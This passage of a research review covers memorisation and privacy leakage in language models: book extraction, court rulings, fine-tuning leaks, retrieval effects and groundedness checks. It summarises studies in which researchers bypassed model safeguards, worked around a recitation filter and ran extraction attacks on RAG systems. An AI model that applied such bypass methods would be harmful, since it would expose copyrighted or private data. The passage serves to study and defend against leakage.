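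This figure is compatible with an overlap rate of 7% to 15%, because the two studies counted different things. Aerni and colleagues counted any ten or so words that appear anywhere on the web, while OpenAI's expert counted verbatim copies, presumably of the publishers' articles. The expert's result depends on how long a passage had to be to count as a copy.

The figure also comes from a party to the case. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of one of OpenAI's briefs, the company contends that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. The publishers had expected more before they had the conversations. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) quoted their estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, would contain relevant output. The publishers also dispute how the sample came about.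 In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable, and of forcing the publishers to accept the 20 million.

### Requests for a known book

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books are under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain.

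The researchers gave a model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. Only if the response roughly matched the real text did they ask for more, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, when it reached the end of the book, or when they had made a fixed number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards.

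A test designed for 50 tokens does not suit an output of tens of thousands of words, so the researchers devised a measure called near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. A program calculates it in four steps:

1. It finds runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
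3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discards any result shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words that are left, m, and divides by the number of words in the book, |B|.

The result is nv-recall = m / |B|. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made small errors that broke the match into fragments. The program joined these fragments into a single block of 141 matching words, which was counted. Some of Gemini's text for *The Da Vinci Code* also contained matching fragments, but they were too short and scattered to be counted.

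The measure tends to undercount reproduced text. It can miss passages that come out in the wrong order, it counts a repeated passage only once, and its minimum of 100 words is well above the usual 37. It has to be strict because the researchers could not inspect the training data and had to infer from the length of a match that the model had trained on the book. As a check, they included a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

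For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run for each model gave these results:

| Model | Safeguards bypassed? | nv-recall | Longest block | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

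Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the figure reflects where it stopped rather than how much of the book is in its weights. Defeating its safeguards also often took 10 to 1,000 times as many attempts as defeating those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The "No" for Gemini needs qualifying because, in early runs, Google's filter against reciting copyrighted material cut off the model's responses partway through a book. The researchers changed their requests and settings to make this happen less often, and the model still reproduced most of the book.

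These are among the most striking results in the study. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books (this one, *1984* and the two in the public domain), but no model got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. The researchers also mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised, which made success more likely. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them.

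A model can also follow a book closely without copying it. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, although its text, in different words, had the right characters in the right scene fighting the same enemies. A high-scoring copy can still have flaws. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* covered 97.5% of the novel but repeated long stretches of it.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic's chat interface no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have released several generations of models since then. It is hard to predict how well the procedure would work on them, because larger models tend to memorise more, but developers also revise refusals and filters with each release.

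### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can lead a model to reproduce text from its original training that it previously withheld, or to reproduce the fine-tuning data.

Evidence for the first kind is fairly strong. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its alignment. The model then produced passages from *New York Times* articles. The articles were not in the fine-tuning data, so the passages must already have been in the weights, and alignment had only made the model less likely to output them.

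Researchers disagree about how much text fine-tuning can release. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning data, and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the study of thirteen books, disputed that figure in detail in September 2026, partly because people planning lawsuits wanted to cite it.

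The disagreement is about the measure, book memorisation coverage. The researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, collected 100 responses, and marked a word of the book as covered if it fell within any match of five or more words. Cooper objects that five words can easily match by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the book's phrases, which a capable model could reassemble into a matching sentence. The researchers removed five-word sequences already in the prompt, but this misses words that the summary gave in a different order.

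The study's own results support the objection. In 24 of the 243 pairings of a book and a model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single response had a match of more than 20 words with its excerpt. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%, and the longest match was 18 words. Running the same test on books published after the models' training would settle the matter, but the researchers did not do this.

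Cooper does not dispute the long matches. The longest was about 460 words, far more than chance or a summary could explain. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can release long passages, but its coverage percentages do not reliably estimate how much of a book is memorised. Cost also limits what a user could do with the method. Cooper estimates that testing GPT-4o on all 81 books cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. The method yields scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book.

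DFM Decoder is a useful example of the second kind of leak because its developers published the data from both rounds of training. They took Comma and trained it on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds from a Danish collection called Dynaword and one-third from Comma's original data. When Barmina and colleagues gave DFM Decoder no prompt, 11% of its responses contained a long match with the Danish collection and only 1.9% contained one with the original data. But when given openings from the original data, DFM Decoder still produced a long match in 11.4% of responses, compared with 13.6% for Comma.

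This was further pre-training on billions of tokens, so the rates may not apply to a company that fine-tunes on a few thousand support tickets. Barbero and colleagues found that open models can also produce text resembling the examples used in the alignment stage.

Leaks of customer or patient records are harder to measure because researchers need both the fine-tuned model and the records, and hospitals and companies can seldom share either. Researchers have to use public data instead. The closest figures come from Borkar and colleagues, who found rates of 4% to 5% for emails and chatbot conversations with the prefix test. Ordinary questions to a fine-tuned assistant would presumably produce far fewer leaks, but the experiments did not measure how many.

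### What courts have made of copied outputs

A copyright claim against an AI company can concern the copies it made for training, the model itself or the model's outputs. Regurgitation is directly relevant to claims about outputs, and it has also become the main evidence about whether a model contains a copy.

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT had reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in its outputs and that the model itself contained copies of them. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had made both claims. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

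The same court considered a similar argument on July 31, 2026, in a case about Suno, a company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, the model, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs. The court reasoned that the model holds a copy because the original can be extracted from it, and compared the weights to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail. An English court had taken the opposite view of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2025. The Munich court also discussed American law for 30 pages and decided that Suno could not rely on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

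American courts have so far concentrated on training. In 2025, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training language models on books was fair use. Both judges also noted, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, that the authors had brought no compelling evidence of the models reproducing their books. The lack of evidence in those two cases does not establish that the models could not reproduce the books, and the researchers later extracted nearly all of two copyrighted novels from one of Anthropic's models.

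In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss several of the news publishers' claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he relied partly on the publishers' many examples of allegedly infringing outputs, which made it plausible that users were infringing with the products' help.

Courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, not whether one copies the other word for word, so a summary may qualify. Judge Stein held that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not similar enough to the originals. But in a related case, he let authors proceed with a claim over summaries of their novels and outlines for sequels. OpenAI had objected that the complaint included no examples of the outputs, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains. Copyright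 protects a novel's plot and characters more strongly than the facts in a news report, so GPT-4.1's retelling of *A Game of Thrones* could matter in court even though it scored 0% for extraction.

In the publishers' case, both sides have asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI cites its 24 instances in 20 million conversations. The publishers argue that copying articles to train models and to use as source material for chatbot answers serves the same purpose as the originals, which is to deliver news to readers. The court had not ruled by November 2, 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

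No American court has yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect a model to count as containing a copy of a particular work only if that work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but reported having no clients as of July 2026.

By this standard, the first *Harry Potter* book has a good chance of counting as a copy inside Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced three-quarters of it for $2.44. *The Duchess War* would not count as a copy in any of the four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case, because it produced more of *Harry Potter* than Gemini did, but only after the researchers defeated its safeguards and spent about $120. If safeguards count in a company's favour, adding an output filter could change a model's legal status without changing its weights.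 Lemley and Cooper call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

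## How supplying documents changes leakage

Most of the leaks described so far came from models given only a prompt. In a RAG system, the model also receives retrieved passages, which change what it is likely to output before any filter is applied. In most experiments, models leak less of their training data when given these passages. However, the reduction ranges from almost nothing to 99%, and the passages may themselves contain private information that the model can repeat.

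### Competition between the weights and the documents

Putting retrieved text before the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change the probability of every token in a memorised passage. Because these probabilities multiply, a small drop in each can make a long copy much less likely. If the retrieved text lowers the probability of each token from 0.99 to 0.95, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage falls from about 60% to about 8%. For a five-token phone number, the chance falls only from about 95% to about 77%.

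Retrieved text lowers these probabilities by making other continuations more likely. After two passages about volcanoes, for example, a model gives more probability to words about volcanoes, which leaves less for a memorised email. The size of the drop depends partly on how firmly the model learnt the memorised material. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines facts rather than memorised passages, in cases where a document contradicts what the model has learnt and either could influence the answer. A Llama model followed the document 84.6% of the time for the facts it had learnt least firmly, but only 53.8% for those it had learnt most firmly.

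Some researchers have looked for this competition inside the network and found attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that seemed to favour either the context or the training data. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict, so adjusting a single head does not dependably make a model rely on its documents over its training data.

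Added text may also affect leakage simply by taking up the start of the input. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text and public-domain books. Given the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 book excerpts that it had seen 128 times. Recall fell sharply when the prefix came from slightly further into the excerpt, and a longer prefix only partly restored it. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on the earliest tokens in the input to retrieve memorised text. Retrieved passages usually come before the user's prompt, so they would move the prompt away from the start, whatever their topic. The study did not test retrieval, so this is only a possible cause.

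### The first measurement

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, were the first to measure how retrieval affects training-data leaks. They ran two tests on GPT-Neo 1.3B, whose training data include the Enron emails. In the first, they gave the model 5,000 short prompts designed to elicit contact details. In the second, they gave it the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training emails and counted the output as a reconstruction if its ROUGE-L similarity to the real continuation exceeded 0.5. They repeated both tests with different kinds of text in front of the prompt. The table counts only details and passages from the training data.

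| Text added before the prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Reconstructed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 213 |
| 50 tokens of random characters | 62 | 17 | 211 |
| An instruction to protect private data | 252 | 7 | 203 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 34 |
| Retrieved emails from another archive | 4 | 17 | 33 |

Supplying Wikipedia passages reduced leaked addresses by 99% and email reconstructions by two-thirds. Token probabilities alone would suggest a larger drop for the reconstructions, because they are longer. The prompts probably explain why the opposite happened. The opening of a real email is a strong cue for the rest of it, while the short prompts for contact details did not point to any particular email, so other text could easily divert the model.

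The result with random characters fits this explanation. Adding them removed three-quarters of the leaked addresses but hardly any reconstructions, so a weak cue failed even when the added text was meaningless.

Zeng and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a model with retrieved documents uses them instead of its training data. They point to the last row of the table, where the model often gave out contact details from the retrieved emails. They also suggest that RAG could protect training data. But 50 random tokens are a poor comparison for passages of ordinary prose, which are probably longer and look much more like training text. Testing whether the content of the documents matters would require irrelevant passages of the same kind and length.

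### Leaks over a whole conversation

Khaderi and colleagues included this comparison in their study of Enron contact details and extended the test from single questions to conversations. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and two Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion. For each setting, they ran 200 scripted ten-turn conversations three times, with different random seeds. A retriever added two 120-word Wikipedia passages at every turn. The researchers searched the whole Wikipedia collection for the listed addresses and phone numbers and found none, so the retrieved text could not have supplied them.

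They also varied the conversation history. With full history, the model received all earlier turns along with the current prompt. With cleared history, it received only the current prompt and any retrieved passages.

To count leaks, let Oₜ be the listed items in the response at turn t, and Iₜ the listed items anywhere in the model's input at that turn. The new leaks at turn t are

Oₜ − (O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₜ₋₁) − Iₜ

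where the minus signs remove items from the set. Suppose the opening prompt contains one address, which the model repeats at turn 1. It then produces a second address at turns 2 and 5 and a phone number at turn 7. The total is two leaks, because the first address was in the input and the second counts only once.

Removing Iₜ excluded the 29% to 53% of raw matches mentioned earlier, nearly all of them addresses from the message header in the opening prompt. Full history keeps that header in the input for all ten turns, so counting items already in the input would confuse the effect of history with the effect of having more addresses to copy. For Pythia 12B without retrieval, full history gave 16% fewer leaks than cleared history when the researchers excluded items in the input, but about 10% more matches when they included them. The researchers therefore do not treat the 16% reduction as evidence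 that keeping the history protects privacy. In a second experiment, where the prompts contained none of the listed items, only 12 of 11,644 matches were in the input.

The next table gives the average number of leaks per conversation. The last column compares the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length from the same Wikipedia collection.

| Model | History | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction | Share of the reduction that random passages also gave |
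|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Cleared | 0.51 | 0.13 | 74% | 91% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Cleared | 1.68 | 0.29 | 83% | 96% |
| Pythia 12B | Cleared | 1.87 | 0.33 | 82% | 99.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | Full | 0.91 | 0.64 | 30% | 47% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Full | 1.77 | 1.09 | 38% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | Full | 1.57 | 1.16 | 26% | 69% |

With cleared history, random passages reduced leakage almost as much as retrieved ones, so nearly all of the reduction came from having more text in the input. This is evidence against the idea that the model leaks less because it finds what it needs in the documents. The evidence is limited because even the retrieved passages were barely relevant, since Wikipedia is of little use for finding an Enron employee's phone number. A company's RAG system will often retrieve a document that answers the question, and the experiment did not test that case. With full history, the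 results for random passages were too noisy to separate the effect of the passages' content from the effect of adding text.

The reductions with cleared history also depend heavily on a few prompts. Without retrieval, Pythia 12B produced about 1.3 of its 1.87 leaks per conversation in the last three turns, mostly in response to two prompts that mentioned Enron by name. With retrieval, it produced 0.06 in those turns. Every conversation used the same prompts at these turns, and with the history cleared, nothing else differed between conversations. The 82% reduction is therefore stronger evidence about those two prompts than about prompts in general.

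Once retrieval was on, keeping the full conversation history gave 3.6 to 4.9 times as many leaks as clearing it, and the ratio was about the same with random passages. Keeping only the last turn still gave 104%, 112% and 125% as many leaks as full history in the three models, and keeping the last two, three or five turns did not give significantly fewer leaks than full history. Only clearing the history reduced leaks, but a chatbot without history cannot understand a follow-up question such as "and what about the second one?"

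The study does not establish why one turn has so much effect. A reply that reads like an Enron email may prompt more Enron text once it becomes part of the next input. A model that sees more names could also guess more addresses, since most of the leaked addresses follow a standard pattern. But when the researchers excluded every address that could be put together from words in the input or the reply, full history still gave 3.6 to 4.4 times as many leaks with retrieval. Guessing does not explain most of the phone numbers either. Someone who knew the first six digits and guessed the rest would hit a listed number 4% to 7% of the time, while 21% to 41% of the models' new numbers were on the list.

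Most of the contact details the models produced were still not on the list. Only 18% to 28% of the new email addresses were real addresses from the Enron archive, and a person without the list could not have told which ones were real.

The researchers also tested whether retrieval would increase leakage in conversations that build up context over several turns. They tried three styles of conversation and found no evidence that it did. Leakage was lower with retrieval in eight of the nine combinations of model and style, and about the same in the ninth.

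All three models are old, were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, and have had no alignment training. The only personal data in the study were the Enron contact details. The percentages may therefore be quite different for a modern chatbot, although there is no obvious reason why the effect of history would disappear. The study did not test an output filter, but Khaderi and colleagues recommend one as an additional safeguard because some leaks remained even with retrieval on and the history cleared. They add that developers should not build the filter using the list of real details they will later use to evaluate it.

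### Which memorised passages still come out

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual passages to test whether retrieval makes every memorised passage a little less likely or stops some and leaves others unchanged. Averages cannot distinguish between these two effects. For each of 50,000 web passages, the paper computes the probability that a model would continue with the true next 32 tokens when given no added text, the most relevant document from a collection of about 68,000, or the least relevant one. The models were versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions.

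They called a passage exposed if the continuation had a probability above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. This threshold is very low, since someone would need around six million attempts for an even chance of seeing a passage just above it. The table gives the number of exposed passages for the shortest and longest prefixes.

| Model | Prefix | No added text | Relevant document | Irrelevant document |
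|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 106 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 tokens | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 tokens | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 665 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 tokens | 582 | 592 | 580 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 tokens | 571 | 567 | 568 |

A relevant document reduced the number of exposed passages by 15% to 18% in two models when the prefix was short, but made practically no difference with a 128-token prefix. With the longest prefix, the median probability also hardly changed in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and an irrelevant document slightly raised it in Falcon. The median matters here because the threshold for exposure is low, so the count could miss a large drop in probability. A passage that fell from 0.9 to one in a million would still count as exposed.

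These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that supplying Wikipedia passages prevented two-thirds of reconstructions from 100-token prefixes. The two studies differ in model size (GPT-Neo 1.3B is much smaller), data (emails versus general web text), and measurement (one judged generated text by similarity, while the other computed exact probabilities). No experiment has yet varied these one at a time, so it would be unwise to assume that the larger reduction applies to current models.

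Relevance did matter when the prefix was short. Replacing the irrelevant document with the relevant one cut the median probability by about half in OLMo 2 and Falcon and by about 70% in Llama 3. This gives some support to Zeng and colleagues' explanation, but only for passages with a weak cue.

Most of the passages that changed status started close to the threshold, and the change could go either way. In one case, OLMo 2 had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of correctly continuing a government press release on personal income. When the press release followed a passage about taxes in Alaska, the chance fell to about one in a billion. In another, Llama 3 alone had about a 6 in 10 billion chance of correctly continuing the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". When the opening followed retrieved text that included a discussion of words for people who love silence, the chance rose to about 1 in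 6,700, so testing the model alone would have missed this passage.

Ordinary users usually give the model only a weak cue, because they ask a question without pasting in a long stretch of a training document. Retrieval therefore probably prevents more accidental leaks than deliberate extractions. Satvaty and colleagues also found that putting the prefix inside a chat format, as a chatbot would, lowered measured memorisation much more than any retrieved document did. Their main results don't use this format, so they overstate how much memorised text a chatbot would output.

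### Exposure of the retrieved documents

Text copied from a retrieved document doesn't count as a leak here, because it was in the model's input, but the user may still have had no right to see it. When Zeng and colleagues used the second email archive for retrieval, GPT-Neo output 17 phone numbers from its training data, down from 27 without retrieval. It also output 65 from the retrieved emails, so the total roughly tripled.

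Chatbots with alignment training also revealed text from documents supplied to them. The researchers connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to a collection of doctor-patient conversations and tried to extract them. Of 250 prompts about particular diseases, 183 produced at least 20 consecutive tokens from a retrieved conversation. A groundedness check would not flag such a response, because the documents support it.

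Newer models are no safer in this respect. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six known extraction methods on systems built around recent models, with 200 queries per test. When the documents were Enron emails, the most effective method recovered 88% of the maximum possible number of passages from Gemini 3 Flash and 83% from GPT-5.1. The same method recovered only 7% from DeepSeek-V3, but another recovered 64%.

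Models that were better at following instructions tended to expose more, with a correlation of 0.58. Systems whose answers stuck more closely to the retrieved documents also exposed more. Developers want RAG answers to be grounded in the documents, but this also makes the answers more likely to reveal their source. Summarising the passages before giving them to the model reduced exposure but made the answers less faithful. Zeng and colleagues had found that summaries roughly halved copying in general, but slightly increased the number of contact details revealed when the prompts asked for them, presumably because a good summary keeps the details relevant to the question.

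A system can also breach privacy without quoting anything. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) covers attempts to find out whether a particular document is in a RAG system's collection. If the collection belongs to a cancer clinic, confirming that it holds a person's record reveals a good deal about that person.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems and found that information can escape at several points, including the stored collection, the retrieved passages and the users' own prompts. Each point needs its own protection. For instance, removing names from the collection protects every later stage, but a clerk who has to look up a customer by name then can't use the system, so names have to be protected after retrieval instead. The operator can choose between these options because documents in a collection, unlike passages memorised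 in the weights, can be edited, deleted or restricted to certain users.

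## How a groundedness check scores a response

A groundedness check examines the model's final text and scores how well the source documents support it. Retrieval makes some leaks less likely, and access rules protect the stored documents, but neither examines this text. The operator can calculate the score in several ways, and the choice can determine whether a sentence with a leaked phone number reaches the user.

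### From human ratings to automatic checks

At first, people rated groundedness by hand. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, introduced a groundedness score for Google's LaMDA chatbots, which tended to make plausible statements that contradicted established sources. Crowdworkers judged the responses, and the score was

groundedness = (responses with claims about the world that authoritative sources support) / (all responses with claims about the world)

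If 60 of 100 responses contain claims about the external world and sources support the claims in 45 of those 60, groundedness is 75%. The other 40 responses, such as "That's a great idea", don't affect the score.

Thoppilan and colleagues also describe a more precise procedure from the same period, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A rater first decides whether the information in a response is clear enough to identify, and then whether a source supports all of it, so a single unsupported detail fails the response. Current checks use much the same test, but with a model as the rater, often judging one sentence at a time.

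The choice of sources has also changed. LaMDA's raters looked for any authoritative source, so a Wikipedia paragraph that the model reproduced from its weights would have counted as grounded. Current checks test only whether a chosen set of documents supports the response. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) calls this kind of support "grounding" and calls support from common world knowledge "factuality".

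### Dividing the response into claims

Suppose a bank's assistant answers from the price list in the AWS manual, which gives a $10 monthly fee for a checking account and no charge for domestic transfers. It writes: "Happy to help! The monthly fee for a checking account is $10. Domestic transfers are free. For anything else, call Maria Keller on 555-0142." The name and phone number come from old support tickets in the fine-tuning data and are not in the price list.

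The check first divides the response into claims. The simplest method is to treat each sentence as one claim, as Google's check does. But a sentence often contains several facts, and the check then has to give them a single verdict. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for that check, gives the example "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*. The source names Winslet but not Pitt, so the whole sentence counts as ungrounded. This rule is safer for catching leaks, but it doesn't show the operator which half was wrong.

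Checking smaller claims gives a more precise result. RefChecker breaks a response into triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Titanic – starred – Brad Pitt". According to the overview *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, this method did 4 to 9 points better than coarser ones. It also requires more calls to the checker and an extra model to split the response, and that model can drop or distort a detail.

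Splitting a response into claims can also remove information that a claim needs. "It was released in 1997" doesn't identify the film without the sentence before it, so the checker needs either the whole response or a version of the claim with the film's name in place of "it". Otherwise, the checker may match the pronoun to the wrong thing.

The checker next decides which claims need support. In the bank example, "Happy to help!" states no fact, and a check that required a source for it would flag nearly every friendly reply. Google's check marks each sentence as requiring a grounding check or not, and it skips sentences like "Here is what I found." The older of Amazon's two versions does not skip them, so conversational phrasing lowers the score. Skipping a sentence that does state a fact is worse for privacy. If the checker classes "You could always try Maria on 555-0142" as small talk,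 no later step will examine the number.

### Choosing the evidence

The checker then compares each claim with the documents the operator sends, and the choice of documents is a common source of error. If a customer gives an account number early in the conversation and the assistant repeats it later, a check that receives only the retrieved documents will flag the number as unsupported, even though it was in the assistant's context.

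Some checkers evaluate a claim against all the documents together, while others score it against each passage separately and keep the best result. Amazon's check combines all the sources. Google's accepts up to 200 separate passages, and Google Cloud recommends dividing a large document into smaller ones with labels such as the author and title. Short passages make the relevant text easier to find and cite. But a checker that scores passages separately will probably reject a correct claim that depends on two of them. For example, if one passage gives a monthly fee of $10 and another says that the fee doubles for overdrawn accounts, neither alone supports the claim that an overdrawn account costs $20 a month.

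The check can also cite the wrong passage for a claim that the source supports. In one of Google's examples, the response gives 1997 as the release year of *Titanic*. The check gives the response a support score of 0.99, but the passage it cites for the date does not include 1997, although another passage in the source does. The error does not affect the score, but it would mislead anyone who used the citation to verify the claim.

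The order of the passages can also affect the verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used a model with 9 billion parameters to judge 300 claims against fixed evidence. A single reading gave 186 correct verdicts, while a vote over five readings with the passages in different orders gave 196. On 8% of the claims, one method was right and the other wrong.

### Scoring entailment

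For each claim, the checker estimates the probability that the source entails it. Models trained for this task, known as natural language inference (NLI), classify the source as entailing the claim, contradicting it, or being neutral toward it. Only entailment counts as support. The price list neither contradicts nor entails Maria Keller's phone number, so the claim should get a low score.

If the checker reads m passages separately, the score of claim i is usually the highest of the m probabilities:

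sᵢ = max { P(passage 1 entails claim i), …, P(passage m entails claim i) }

Entailment is stricter than a search for matching words. In another of the bank examples from AWS, a customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card and the assistant answers 23.99%. The price list gives that figure as the charge for late payments, so the check should reject the answer, even though a search for "23.99%" would find a match.

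It can be hard to tell a contradiction from a neutral source. In an example from the Chinese edition of Microsoft's quick-start guide, *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, the source gives a bank employee's pay as $10 an hour and the response gives it as $12. Most readers would call this a contradiction, but the check describes the source as "neutral". It flags the response, as it would with either label.

Other mistakes do change the verdict. Kenthapadi and colleagues report that entailment models often struggle with three kinds of claim:

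- Claims about time, such as "the patient's latest blood pressure is 130/80", where the checker has to compare the dates of several readings.
- Negative claims, such as "none of the reviews mention that the breakfast was bad", which no single passage can establish.
- Claims about quantity, such as "many guests appreciated the free breakfast", which require the checker to count.

All three require reasoning across the source. Checking a leaked email address or phone number seldom does, since it is either in the documents or not. But a checker trained on ordinary sentences may still give too little weight to a few wrong digits.

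### Combining the scores and setting a threshold

A filter has to turn the claims' scores into one decision about the response. Suppose the three factual sentences in the bank example score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.6, the decision depends on how the check combines them:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.97 + 0.91 + 0.22) / 3 | 0.70 | Pass |
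| Share of claims scoring at least 0.6 | 2 / 3 | 0.67 | Pass |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.22 | Fail |

The checker has correctly given the phone number a low score, but the response still passes because its mean score is high enough. The problem is worse in longer responses. If the assistant adds seven more sentences that each score 0.95, the mean rises to about 0.88, and the response still contains the phone number. An average is a reasonable measure of a system's overall quality, which is what LaMDA's researchers wanted. To stop a leak, the operator needs to use the minimum score, or another rule that fails a response for a single bad claim.

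When a response's score is the minimum of its sentence scores, one low score is enough to reject it, so each additional sentence raises the chance of a mistaken rejection. The operator can make such mistakes less harmful by removing only the sentence that failed instead of rejecting the whole response.

Google Cloud describes its overall score as a loose approximation of the fraction of claims that the source supports. The response with the false sentence about Brad Pitt and one true sentence scored 0.54. A cutoff of 0.6 would block it, but adding a second true sentence would presumably raise the score to about two-thirds, and the response would pass. Developers who want a stricter rule can request a score for each sentence and use the lowest.

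A higher threshold stops more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. No threshold is right for every checker, because their scores are not on a common scale. AWS warns that the two versions of its check can score the same response differently and tells customers to retest their thresholds before switching versions.

Operators should test a threshold on different examples from the ones they used to choose it. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) combined a cheap checker with an expensive one and used a threshold to decide which claims to send to the expensive one. The combination scored 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the test claims and 74.1% when they chose it on separate claims.

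### Kinds of checker

The oldest automatic checkers in common use are entailment models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) traces them from FactCC in 2020 to SummaC and AlignScore. One widely used entailment model, built on Google's T5, is named after *TRUE*, a 2022 benchmark for factual consistency. According to Kenthapadi and colleagues, the main advantages of entailment models are that they are small enough to run on every response and that a separate call for each sentence shows which passage supports it.

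MiniCheck, released in 2024, is a small model trained to compare claims with documents. Its developers used synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims because human labels are expensive. According to *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, a version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) explains that the company Vectara has used its own small checker, HHEM, since 2023 to rank language models by how often their summaries add unsupported material. On that ranking in October 2026, Hobbs and Hinson found rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Supplying a document clearly does not guarantee a grounded answer, although the checker's mistakes affect the exact rates.

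A third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether the source supports the claim. It is better than a small entailment model at reasoning and at handling heavily paraphrased responses, but it costs more. In 2024, Kenthapadi and colleagues considered this method less practical for checking responses while users wait.

Large judges have biases that a simple entailment model lacks, and Do Rosario and Atef list sensitivity to the order of the material, a preference for long answers and a preference for text that the judge wrote. Google DeepMind (2024) used three models from different companies as judges for FACTS Grounding, its benchmark of 1,719 examples, and averaged their scores. A large judge could also rely on information from its training and approve a true statement that the documents do not contain, so developers instruct it to use only the evidence supplied.

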